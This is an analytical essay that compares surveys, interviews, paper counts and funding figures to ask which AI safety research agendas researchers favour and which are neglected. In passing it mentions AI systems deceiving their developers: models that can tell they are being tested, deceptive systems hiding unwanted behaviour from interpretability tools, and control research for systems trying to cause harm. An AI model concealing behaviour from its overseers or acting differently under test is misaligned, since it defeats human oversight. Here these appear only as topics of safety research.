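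The topics that alignment researchers usually mean by "theory" ranked somewhat higher. Designs for verifiably safe AI came 45th of 76, decision theory 53rd and formal verification 54th. Embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. Its 11 raters gave it an average of 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, so they leaned slightly towards calling it important and were neutral about what $10 million would achieve.

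Respondents disagreed sharply about some of these areas, most of all verifiably safe designs. Twelve people rated that area, with standard deviations of about 1.6 for importance and 1.7 for tractability. An even split between the lowest and highest possible answers would give a standard deviation of about 2. The mean tractability rating of 3.33 therefore describes their views poorly, and a funding decision would depend heavily on whether the funder trusts the optimists or the sceptics.

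Ratings for interpretability were just as mixed. Checking and applying its methods came 13th, but analysing features and circuits came 60th, one place below embedded agency. Features are the concepts a network represents internally, and circuits are the parts that work together to compute something, so analysing them is close to the core of mechanistic interpretability. The specialists who rated this area disagreed almost as much as those who rated verifiably safe designs. Someone who sees in AE Studio's results that researchers favour interpretability could easily fund the kind that these specialists rated lowest.

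### Specialists rating their own fields

A different panel rated each area, so the ranking compares cyber specialists' opinion of cyber tests with theorists' opinion of theory. A more generous panel moves its field up the ranking. The form's introduction also told respondents that their answers would help inform funding priorities, which gave them a reason to rate their own work highly. The survey was anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues say they can't confirm whether respondents did this.

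Research on expert forecasts suggests that the tractability scores may be too high. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied German and Austrian surveys about future technologies. Experts who rated their own knowledge highest tended to be too optimistic, partly because they underestimated the problems of developing a technology and getting people to use it. Experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. If every panel of AI specialists were too optimistic by a similar amount, the ranking of areas would stay mostly the same. But panels with more people from industry might overrate tractability more, and the published tables don't show who rated each area.

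Specialists can also be harsh about work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators at a university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals nearer their own expertise and to highly novel ones. They judged detailed plans, in which an expert can spot particular flaws, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' respondents judged whole areas from a short description. Tichy's forecasts are a closer comparison, so I expect specialists to be too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. That makes the low scores for theory harder to dismiss, because they came from people who had chosen theory as a field they knew.

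Replacing specialists with outsiders might make the ratings worse. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their knowledge improved the evaluations at least as much as their bias harmed them. Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know the field less well. With three raters for an area, the score would depend on one or two people even if the panel were well mixed.

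### How far the surveys agree

O'Brien and colleagues' results broadly match the order in AE Studio's survey. The table gives the average promise score of the ranked areas in the fields closest to AE Studio's four groups.

| AE Studio's group, in order | Closest field in the 2025 survey | Average promise |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding existing models | Tests for specific dangers | 19.8 |
| | Science of evaluation | 16.5 |
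| | Interpretability | 13.5 |
| Controlling the model | Training methods for alignment and safety | 12.4 |
| Making the AI solve the problem | Scalable oversight | 11.8 |
| Theory work | Theory and provable safety | 10.7 |

Scalable oversight includes using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. The match is rough, and the lower groups are close enough that a few different answers could change their order. Evaluations lead by a much larger margin, and they lead in both surveys even though the surveys asked different questions and recruited respondents differently.

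Even so, the second survey does not independently confirm the first. Berg and colleagues list Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR among their respondents' employers. O'Brien and colleagues, who mainly invited people who had written key papers, cite work from both organisations as examples in their list of areas. Some people may have answered both surveys, and anonymity makes it impossible to count them. Those who answered only one would still have read many of the same papers and applied to the same funders, so they could share the same mistakes.

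Newer work has not yet repeated the comparison. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe various risks were, but not how easily those risks could be reduced. It proposes a separate study to rate mitigations on effectiveness and tractability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, still emphasize evaluations and agent monitoring, but publish no scores. They particularly want evaluations that work even when a model can tell it is being tested. They also observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. O'Brien and colleagues' importance question assumes that someone will implement the solutions, so a high score for monitoring doesn't mean that more research on it would reduce harm if developers don't use the results.

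## Which work do researchers call neglected or underfunded?

The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues could rate only the areas listed on the form. Other groups asked people what was missing or where more resources should go. In 2024, researchers mostly complained that the field drew on too few disciplines, deferred to a few prominent thinkers and had too little contact with outsiders. In February 2026, a group of safety leaders wanted more effort on policy and on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. Few put technical safety research among their top choices for extra resources.

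### What researchers wrote in their own words

AE Studio's survey included three optional open-ended questions. One asked what, if anything, was neglected in alignment research, and why. The other two asked how the typical alignment researcher differs from other people and whether respondents had anything to add about the state of the field.

Respondents wrote a lot, and the company already had strong opinions on these questions, so it had a large language model summarise the answers. It then wrote four takeaways, which it calls opinionated. It also published the anonymised answers, so readers can check the summary and the takeaways against them.

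According to AE Studio, respondents described a small and insular community that listens too much to a few thought leaders, yet can't agree on a research strategy or coordinate its work. They worried that the field has no reliable way to notice its own mistakes or to measure whether a piece of research has made a difference. Some also complained that nobody has settled what counts as an alignment researcher, and that good communicators may do better than people who make progress.

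The company suggests that coordination and self-correction are neglected "meta-approaches" that funders should support. Neither would make an AI system safer by itself, but they could lead to concrete projects. For example, a small team could take fifty interpretability papers from 2022 and check whether any developer has used their methods since.

Respondents also wanted people from other disciplines to join the field. When MATS asked which disciplines, AE Studio listed cognitive psychology, neuroscience, behavioural science, game theory, ethics, law, sociology and philosophy. One respondent complained that the computer scientists who dominate alignment "don't know much about human nature". But AE Studio found few practical proposals for making the field more multidisciplinary, so a funder who wants to bring in psychologists, for example, would still have to work out what they should do.

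One of the few specific agendas in the takeaways is brain-like AGI, research on how to align a system that learns much as a human brain does. Respondents thought that newcomers could start on it fairly easily and that it might have a large impact. AE Studio was excited to see it there. Because brain-like AGI overlaps with the company's own agenda, this takeaway most needs checking against the original answers.

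None of the takeaways comes with a count, so "numerous" calls for other disciplines could mean eight people or eighty. A language model may also give one person's vivid complaint as much space as a dull one that twenty people share. The call for other disciplines does have independent support, since a majority agreed with it in the multiple-choice part of the survey.

Which agendas researchers call neglected may also depend on who the field recruits. Women in the sample were more likely than men to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them, though this comparison rests on only about a dozen women. Among the 719 applicants to two MATS programmes who gave their gender, mechanistic interpretability attracted the most male-dominated interest and AI governance the most female-dominated. Cooperative AI, the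 study of how AI systems and people can work together, also appealed more to women.

MATS also commented that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms, and asked whether AE Studio had considered sponsoring large prizes for people who scope out promising new directions. This is a more direct claim about underfunding than anything in AE Studio's takeaways. However, a high bar isn't necessarily a mistake, since most speculative proposals may deserve to fail. It would be a mistake if funders rejected proposals for being unusual, which someone could investigate by looking at the rejected applications.

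### What 17 experts thought the field had got wrong

McLean asked his interviewees about big mistakes the AI safety community had made or was making. Many of them described things the community should have done but didn't, so their answers also serve as answers about neglect. The counts below are minimums, and they overlap because one person could raise several complaints.

| Complaint | Interviewees | What the community neglected, on this view |
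|---|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract argument | 9 | Experiments that test the assumptions |
| Too insular | 8 | AI ethics, academia and the social sciences |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 | Clear explanations of the risks |
| Too little independent thought | 4 | People's own judgement |
| Too little faith in policy and public outreach | 3 | Regulation and public opinion |

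The eight who called the community insular gave different reasons. Two thought it had dismissed AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination, even though the two groups want many of the same things, including independent audits. Two wanted more contact with universities, partly because research that appears only on internet forums gets less peer review. Two said that people trained in computer science and mathematics undervalue other disciplines, and two objected to off-putting jargon. These responses give some support to the complaint about insularity that AE Studio reports, and in this case a person counted them.

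One interviewee, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, described what a social scientist would do. She argued that many safety researchers wrongly picture "human values" as a fixed list that everyone shares. In her view, norms emerge from how people behave towards each other, and a capable member of society has to work out which rules currently apply, an ability she calls normative competence. During the Covid pandemic, for instance, people learned when they could safely ignore an old sign telling them to wear a mask. Hadfield was running experiments to see whether AI systems could acquire this ability by learning alongside other systems.

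The most common complaint was about abstract argument, and it seems to conflict with any suggestion that theory is neglected. Most of the nine who made it were criticising long chains of reasoning about how AI might cause a catastrophe, but four also applied it to research. Two of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for relying on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that purely theoretical projects had not worked well in the past and that the current ones would not either.

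Evan Hubinger defended the institute's approach. He said that when its researchers did much of this work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best option. He thought the best work was now all empirical, so his advice for the present was much the same as that of the institute's critics, even though they disagreed about the past. A researcher could accept Hubinger's account and still want a few people to keep working on theory, in case the next generation of systems differs from the models available for experiments.

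Jamie Bernardi and Holly Elmore both explained why the community had overlooked policy for so long. Bernardi blamed a distrust of governments and a lack of faith that people can solve coordination problems. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that safety researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoy technical work. McLean adds that plenty of people now work on AI governance, so the complaint about past neglect doesn't show that policy was still short of people when he did the interviews.

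Interviewees also answered a separate question about which direction would reduce existential risk the most, which gives a better idea of what they wanted next. Six named mechanistic interpretability, though two spoke against it. Four named black-box evaluations, and four wanted research that would help governments and others govern AI. Mechanistic interpretability and black-box evaluations were also the favourites in AE Studio's survey, but its form covered only technical research, so respondents could not vote for governance.

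Ideas that only one or two people raised are perhaps the best candidates for neglected technical work. Ben Cottier mentioned research on off-switches. Engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and other failures, which makes it hard to shut down a dangerous system quickly. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, wanted more work on robustness, the ability of a system to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. Many plans for overseeing powerful AI use one system to supervise another, and he feared that the systems would exploit each other's weaknesses. However, an idea may be rare for good reason, or it may simply not have come up in most of the 17 interviews.

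### Where safety leaders wanted more resources

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees how likely a catastrophe was, when they expected AGI, and where resources should go. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Claude wrote most of the report, and the organisers checked its claims by hand. The questions compared whole categories of risk and types of work, so the results can't help anyone choose between research agendas such as interpretability and corrigibility.

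The organisers asked respondents whether the community tackling existential risks should put more or less into each category "on the current margin", and scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, had a mean score of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good and not merely free of catastrophe, had a mean of +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most alignment research addresses, had a mean of −0.14.

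That last figure combines two groups who disagreed. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may think that companies and governments will have time to take on the problem, and that the community should spend its money elsewhere. Respondents with shorter timelines tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in how worried people were probably explain only part of the split.

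Respondents still considered AI dangerous. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. In their memos for the summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models became more capable. An attendee in the first group could consider misaligned AI a very serious danger and still want to move some money away from work on it.

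A second question asked which types of work most needed significantly more resources. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 options. The four most popular were:

- advocacy
- policy and governance
- corporate advocacy
- relations between China and the United States

Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. If they had all used their three choices and spread them evenly across the options, each option would have received 21%, which is only three or four more people. Because respondents could choose only three options, someone who wanted much more technical research but considered it the fourth most urgent option would have had to leave it out. The result is therefore good evidence that most attendees had other priorities for new resources, but not that they wanted less technical research.

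The memos also suggest that "underfunded" may be the wrong word for much of this work, since attendees broadly agreed that the main constraint on AI safety was talent, not funding. One respondent thought it much more valuable to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations than more junior staff, and said that most existing fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. A talent shortage is compatible with MATS's remark from 2024, because there may be enough money for projects that funders already understand, too few people to run them, and still very little money for unusual ideas.

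### More from a fixed budget, or from a growing one?

The organisers found the slight lean against work on misaligned AI perhaps the most surprising result for this audience. A commenter on the EA Forum was not surprised, because he found the question about the "current margin" confusing. He guessed that some attendees had assumed a fixed total of resources, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Others might have assumed that the total would grow, and voted for more of nearly everything.

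A respondent's answers can depend on which total she has in mind. Suppose the community spends $100 million a year, with 50% going to work on misaligned AI takeover and 10% to work on AI-enabled human takeover, and a respondent would like those shares to be 40% and 20%, with the other 40% going to everything else.

| Risk | Spending now | What she wants if the total stays at $100m | What she wants if the total grows to $150m |
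|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | $50m | $40m ("less") | $60m ("more") |
| AI-enabled human takeover | $10m | $20m ("more") | $30m ("much more") |
| Everything else | $40m | $40m (no change) | $60m ("more") |

Her priorities are the same in both cases, but her answer on misaligned AI changes from −1 to +1. If everyone at the summit had shared her priorities, and 57% had imagined a fixed total while 43% imagined a growing one, the mean would have been −0.14, the published figure. Respondents with the same priorities could therefore have produced a result that looks like a divided community with a slight preference for cuts.

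Nobody knows how many attendees read the question each way. One, who thought all the issues deserved much more support, instead answered according to which seemed most neglected. The score for human takeover is less sensitive to this ambiguity, since the imaginary respondent wants more spending on it under either reading, although assuming a growing budget would inflate the score. The ambiguity also doesn't easily explain the split by timelines, unless people who expect AGI soon were more likely to assume a growing budget.

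### Did the summit shape its own results?

The same commenter's more serious objection was that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had then recommended memos by some of the most central people in that group. Several widely read memos promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then surveyed the attendees and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers" in the field. He called this an echo chamber, and estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

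The organiser who ran the survey accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that the summit selected for people with certain beliefs, which he thought fair for an event about existential risk. He confirmed that some talks and several of the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after seeing them. But he doubted this had much effect. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did very well in those votes, while some that the organisers had recommended did less well. He thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, although he did not have full data.

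The votes show that attendees liked memos about human takeover, but they are weak evidence of whether attendees arrived with that opinion or got it from the memos. Comparing early and late answers is more informative. If people who answered early were just as keen on work on human takeover as those who answered late, the reading list can't have had much influence. The organisers could still have gathered people who already agreed, so the first half of the objection would stand.

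A second commenter thought the summit had under-represented other groups that worry about existential risk, including people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, and people who study safety as a social or multi-agent problem. An attendee replied that about half of the groups he listed were "decently" represented. The second commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the prevailing view, and guessed that the summit would do neither very well nor very badly by that standard. He also objected that averaging the attendees' answers doesn't show what the real intellectual leaders think, because a gathering of this size mixes a few of them with many other people.

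These criticisms probably weaken the result on human takeover more than the result on technical research, because the reading list promoted the former directly. The memos are a less obvious source of technical research's low ranking, but a different guest list could easily have changed it. A few academic machine-learning researchers could have added the three or four votes needed to raise it to the average.

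### A field can be off track and still not come first

In one of its 2026 polls on priorities, CaML asked whether research on preventing vast suffering (s-risks) was making good progress and on track. The mean answer in the open poll was −2.0 on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). Only 3 of 73 voters agreed, and none agreed strongly.

Even so, voters on average disagreed when CaML asked whether s-risk work was more important at the margin than work on existential risks (the mean was −1.2). Respondents' comments help to explain why people might hold both views. One said that the area had few viable research directions, and another that the lack of clear feedback made progress hard to judge. If nobody knows how to use more money, poor progress is a reason to look for better ideas before hiring anyone. AE Studio's respondents, who doubted that alignment was on track,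 might have given a similar answer about some alignment agendas if asked.

Unlike the open poll, CaML's panel of 14 researchers leaned towards s-risk work for additional funding, with a mean of +1.2, though the panellists disagreed more on this question than on any other. The panel's membership, which Howie Lempel objected to, could account for the whole difference. He counted about five panellists who work mainly on animals or digital minds, one who focuses on astronomical suffering, and at least one more with an unusual interest in suffering, which makes about half the panel. If those seven had averaged +4, the other seven would have averaged −1.6, slightly less favourable than the open poll. The actual votes may have been split differently, but the panel's average doesn't show that expertise makes people favour s-risk work. CaML replied to Lempel by defending the inclusion of people who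 had thought deeply about the subject, and offered to state the panel's leaning more prominently.

In the open polls, 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Interpretability was the tool that McLean's interviewees named most often, and Hubinger had favoured it because he thought nothing else could rule out deception. The vote is a reason to doubt that interpretability will rule out deception, but someone who shares the voters' pessimism could still want more interpretability research. The panel was much less sure that AI systems will be able to hide such behaviour, with a mean of +0.4, and one member thought that the tools would work if developers took reasonable precautions during training.

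### Neglected compared with what?

In CaML's open polls, voters disagreed most over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. They agreed far more on the underlying value, with 89% agreeing that compassion should be among the traits developers promote in AI systems. Part of the disagreement came from the word "neglected", which people have used in these surveys to make at least three different comparisons.

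| Neglected compared with | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Its importance | A panellist who thought few safety researchers take non-human suffering seriously, given how many animals there are | Agreement on how much is at stake |
| Other work | Cotra and Greenblatt, who wanted more evaluations relative to interpretability | Figures for people and money |
| The respondent's own interests | A researcher who names the agenda that he or she already works on | Support from people in other areas |

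The first two comparisons can give opposite answers. If 50 people work on a danger that accounts for 10 points of risk, and 10 people work on one that accounts for 1 point, the second danger has fewer people in total but more per point of risk (10, compared with 5 for the first). A respondent who compares effort with importance will therefore call the first danger neglected. This may be why some summit attendees wanted even more work on misaligned AI, although it is already the field's central concern.

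How neglected an area looks also depends on whose work people count. One summit respondent wanted the community to do less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. The respondent preferred work on authoritarian takeover, partly because those same agencies might be the source of the danger. Someone who counted only the community's own projects could reach a different conclusion about both areas. CaML's voters also used different comparisons, and some compared safety researchers with the general public.

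The third comparison is the hardest to detect. Hadfield wanted more work on normative competence, which she was already doing herself. This could be bias, but people also choose their work because they think it is important and neglected, so the overlap alone doesn't discredit her. Support from people with nothing to gain is better evidence. A majority of alignment researchers told AE Studio that their field should draw on more disciplines. They were mostly recommending other people's skills, and some would have to compete with the newcomers for grants. The summit's preference for policy work is harder to judge, since some of the leaders who chose it may run policy organisations.

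## Where do researchers and money actually go?

Alignment researchers mostly work in the areas that survey respondents favored. Evaluations, interpretability and methods for training and monitoring existing models account for almost 80% of the papers in the 2025 Shallow review. Theory, which AE Studio's respondents rated lowest, accounts for 8%. The match is worse for specific agendas. The specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed thought highly of research on how AI agents interact, but only a few dozen people seem to work on it. They gave low marks to the branch of interpretability that produces the most papers. Much less is public about money, because the available totals are rarely broken down by agenda.

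### Papers and people in 2025

Arb Research compiled the 2025 edition from papers and posts that appeared between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. It sorted them into 74 agendas in seven groups, and listed each large company's output separately. Adding up the entries in each group gives these totals:

| Group | Examples | Agendas | Papers | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
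| Black-box safety | Training methods, monitoring a model's written reasoning | 25 | 222 (29%) | 311–915+ |
| White-box safety | Interpretability | 14 | 202 (26%) | 384–934 |
| Evaluations | Dangerous-capability tests, attacks on current models | 12 | 183 (24%) | 361–690+ |
| Theory | Agent foundations, corrigibility | 9 | 65 (8%) | 14–73 |
| Multi-agent | Cooperation between AI systems, whose values to align with | 6 | 62 (8%) | 40–65 |
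| Make AI solve it | Debate between AI systems, weak models supervising strong ones | 5 | 25 (3%) | 20–80 |
| Safety by construction | Provably safe designs | 3 | 13 (2%) | 12–115 |

A plus sign, as in "100+", means that at least one estimate in the group has no upper limit. Eleven agendas have no estimate. Two of them are debate and agent foundations, and the other nine are in the black-box group, which includes the work of the companies' post-training teams. These teams adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, and Arb Research puts them at more than 500 people "in some sense".

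The paper counts have a clearer basis than the staff estimates. According to *Methodology*, Arb Research collected about 3,300 candidate links from keyword searches, forum posts and the publications of roughly 120 safety researchers. A language model filtered these links, and people classified the rest. The team also asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew. Mistakes still got through. AE Studio complained that the titles given for its three entries were invented, although the links were correct.

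Arb Research doesn't explain how it estimated staff numbers, and it spent only about two hours on each entry. Many of the ranges are very wide. For example, it estimates that between 10 and 100 people work on monitoring models' written reasoning, which could be anything from one small laboratory to a sixth of the field.

The same person can also appear under several agendas. Adding the lower ends of all the ranges gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents, nearly twice the 600 in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Some of the difference must come from counting people more than once, and some from academics and company staff whom the 2025 analysis leaves out. That analysis has problems too, since it lists the organisation Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

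Even so, the two sources agree on the main pattern. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 120 people in interpretability and 100 in evaluations at active organisations, compared with 8 in agent foundations. Another 4 do theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to explain neural networks mathematically. These categories are crude because each organisation gets only one, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic, for example, fall under interpretability.

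The number of papers on an agenda is a poor measure of how many people work on it. More than 100 people work on safeguards, the filters and monitors that companies run alongside their models, but the review lists only six papers on them. The eight theory agendas with staff estimates have 55 papers from an estimated 14 to 73 people. Theorists produce little besides papers, while a company can put a better filter straight into its product. Theory accounts for 8% of the papers but probably a smaller share of the people. Even if every theory estimate were at the top of its range and all the others at the bottom, theory would have only 6% of the people, not counting agent foundations.

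### How concentrated is the work?

One way to measure concentration is the effective number of agendas. It is the number of equally sized agendas that would be as concentrated as the real, unequal ones:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If four agendas have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the papers, their squared shares add up to 0.30 (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), and the effective number of agendas is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. It would be 4 if the shares were equal, and 1 if a single agenda had all the papers. Squaring gives large agendas most of the weight, so adding a tiny one hardly changes the result.

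Applied to the papers in the 2025 review, the formula gives different impressions depending on how finely one divides the field:

| How the work is divided | Number of categories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| By agenda | 74 | 42 |
| By group | 7 | 4.5 |
| By group, with interpretability and evaluations combined | 6 | 2.9 |

The last row groups interpretability and evaluations together as ways of understanding existing models, as the 2023 edition did. A reader could conclude from the first row that alignment research is very diverse, and from the last that it is concentrated on about three approaches.

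The first row suits a student who wants a choice of topics, while the broader groups suit a funder who fears that many projects will fail for the same reason. For example, Arb Research lists sparse coding and reverse engineering as separate agendas, but both try to break a network down into parts that people can understand. If networks don't break down that way, both agendas could fail, so counting them separately understates the risk that they fail together.

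The staff estimates are too rough for the same calculation. Many ranges span a factor of ten, and the missing post-training teams could be larger than any other entry.

### What changed after 2023

The review's three editions aren't consistent enough to show a precise trend. The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but Arb Research says this was partly because it searched harder, and it also reorganised the categories. The estimated number of people working on adjusting model behaviour at companies fell from more than 1,000 in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, almost certainly because the guess changed rather than because companies cut that many jobs.

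Some changes in the estimates are large enough to take seriously. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, estimated that about 63 people worked on evaluations, 13 of them at ARC. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put the figure above 100. By 2025, evaluations were a separate group of a dozen agendas, two of which had more than 100 people each. The estimate for sparse coding rose from 10–50 people to 50–100 in a year. Weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones and had been a focus of OpenAI's former Superalignment team, fell from 10–50 people to 2–20.

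This growth did not extend to theory. The learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for one to be aligned with another, had three people in both 2024 and 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped its agent foundations research and turned to policy. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts MIRI's former technical team at 10 people, more than the three remaining agent foundations organisations on its list combined. Some of MIRI's researchers have continued this work elsewhere, so the field lost fewer than 10 people.

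Over a longer period, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in the field in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. The number of these events could still have risen. For example, if the field had 30 events in the first period and 500 in the second, foundations and strategy would have gone from 20 events to 30.

### How many people work on aligning superintelligence?

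All these totals include research on existing models, and some people object to calling much of it alignment. In a 2026 LessWrong post, *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and a co-author argued that almost nobody works on alignment. They used "alignment" to mean ensuring that superintelligent AI systems, which would far exceed human abilities, are aligned with human values or follow human instructions. They wrote the post quickly after talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working on this directly.

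They listed only ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered people at universities or working independently, and probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent. They classed most of the rest of the field as indirect work, including capability evaluations, risk assessment, policy and control. (Control research tries to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is trying to cause harm.) They did not claim this was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment. They later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody is "directly working on superintelligent alignment".

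The most detailed reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. Its author included people working on supervising capable systems, how training generalises to new situations, mechanistic interpretability and testing models for bad behaviour, because he thought the lessons should carry over to more powerful systems. He agreed that methods meant to work at any level of capability had received much less investment, and thought machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrated them. In his view, many people now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and improve the methods as they go.

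The two sides seem to mostly agree about what people are doing, but their estimates differ because they disagree about whether work on current models will still help when AI becomes superintelligent. Someone who expects a sharp break will count only theory and perhaps debate, and get a figure in the dozens, while someone who expects the methods to carry over will also count interpretability and much of the training research, and get hundreds.

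In another reply, a commenter asked whether a method must work for systems of any ability, or only for the first superintelligent ones, which could then help align their successors. The post's definition doesn't distinguish between these goals. The second may be much easier, and current research is more plausibly relevant to it.

Its list also seemed to apply the definition inconsistently. One commenter found it odd to include debate but leave out other training research, since debate generates rewards for training an AI system and clearly won't work at every level of ability. Another asked why ARC's ambitious approach to interpretability counted when work that builds on current interpretability didn't. Others named organisations missing from the list, including MIRI and AE Studio. AE Studio's representative said that it was also working on alignment through its neglected approaches.

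One commenter suggested separating alignment from "meta-alignment", which is work that should help someone solve alignment later but isn't itself a plan for solving it. He put interpretability at Google DeepMind and most of the work at Redwood Research in this category. The distinction is useful for reading the Shallow review, because only some of its 74 agendas describe a way to build an aligned system. The 2024 edition called evaluations "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". A field could spend heavily on evaluations and still have few people designing systems that would pass them.

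Commenters also disagreed about why so few people do theory and whether it is still needed, and the headcount doesn't settle either question. One thought that the field had once expected AGI to require a deep understanding of intelligence, and that theory lost its role when developers built capable systems largely by trial and error. Another replied that trial and error is a bad plan if one failed experiment with a superintelligent system could kill everyone. On that view, theory is still necessary, however poor its record. A third person answered that research on weaker systems is the only realistic preparation, because governments and companies can't delay superintelligence for long.

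### What companies have reason to pay for

Companies employ many of the people in these totals. The 2025 review lists the companies' papers separately, with 21 for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 12 for OpenAI, 6 for Meta, and none for xAI or the Chinese developers.

A company has commercial reasons to favour some agendas. A model that ignores instructions loses customers, and one that helps someone make a weapon could bring lawsuits and regulation. Better training and safeguards reduce both problems in the current product. A theorem about agents that nobody has built may never help the company that paid for it, and if it did, competitors could use it for free. Arb Research's review fits this account. It lists most of the industry as funders of post-training research, but the theory entries that name funders mention government bodies and philanthropies.

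Research that makes AI companies look bad may also be neglected. The 2024 edition describes FAR.AI's aim as doing work that is too big for universities or independent researchers and "not totally aligned with the interests of the labs". Its examples are prototypes of ambitious ideas and embarrassing problems in leading models. Company interests can't fully explain what gets neglected, because companies do publish such problems. An Anthropic team works on deliberately producing misbehaviour in models, and *PSA* credits Google DeepMind with some agent foundations research.

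Outsiders can't always fill the gaps. A commenter on *PSA* observed that companies share less than they used to, and that few outside groups can train large models. Another commenter said that people who make commercial models more honest learn a lot about supervising AI systems, but don't publish it. Counts of papers will miss this unpublished work, even when it is relevant to alignment.

Training programmes probably strengthen the preference for experiments, since newcomers need supervisors. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the programme's largest cohort to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Theory is one of its seven tracks, but the track for hands-on experiments with real models is the largest and the most common way into technical safety research. This matches the priorities of MATS's 2024 applicants and mentors, who ranked theory last.

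### What the funding figures cover

A few organisations provide most of the philanthropic money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives estimates for each, often based on incomplete public information. Manifund, a platform for making public grants, hosts another version with somewhat different figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026, bulletin | Expected in 2026, Manifund version |
|---|---|---|---|
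| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400m–$409m | $1bn | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | $250m |

Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the 2025 total in both versions. The formula used for the effective number of agendas gives about 1.8 effective funders for 2025, so researchers whom Coefficient Giving turned down that year had few other sources of large grants. The number rises to between 2.7 and 3.0 for 2026 if the new money arrives. These figures are approximate, partly because some money passes from one funder to another and is counted twice.

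These totals cover AI safety as a whole, including policy and training programmes, so they don't show how much interpretability or corrigibility received. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) looked up all 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended and found that about 86% of the money went to AI, but it sorted the organisations by broad cause, not by research agenda. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and a total of £27 million in support, which is specifically for alignment research.

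The 2024 Shallow review has the most recent funding figures by agenda, covering publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. Arb Research stopped collecting these figures for the 2025 edition.

| Agenda | Estimated people in 2024 | Announced funding, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Provably safe AI | 10–50 | More than $10m |
| Control (mainly Redwood Research) | 9 | $6.4m |
| ARC's theory work | 1–10 | $1.7m |
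| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | $123,000 |

Control and the learning-theoretic agenda each have fewer than ten people, but control received about $710,000 per person over the two years, compared with $41,000 for the other. The true difference is probably smaller, because the learning-theoretic agenda's $123,000 total apparently leaves out funding that its leader, Vanessa Kosoy, had through a British government programme on provably safe AI. Experiments with AI models also require computing power, which mathematicians mostly don't need.

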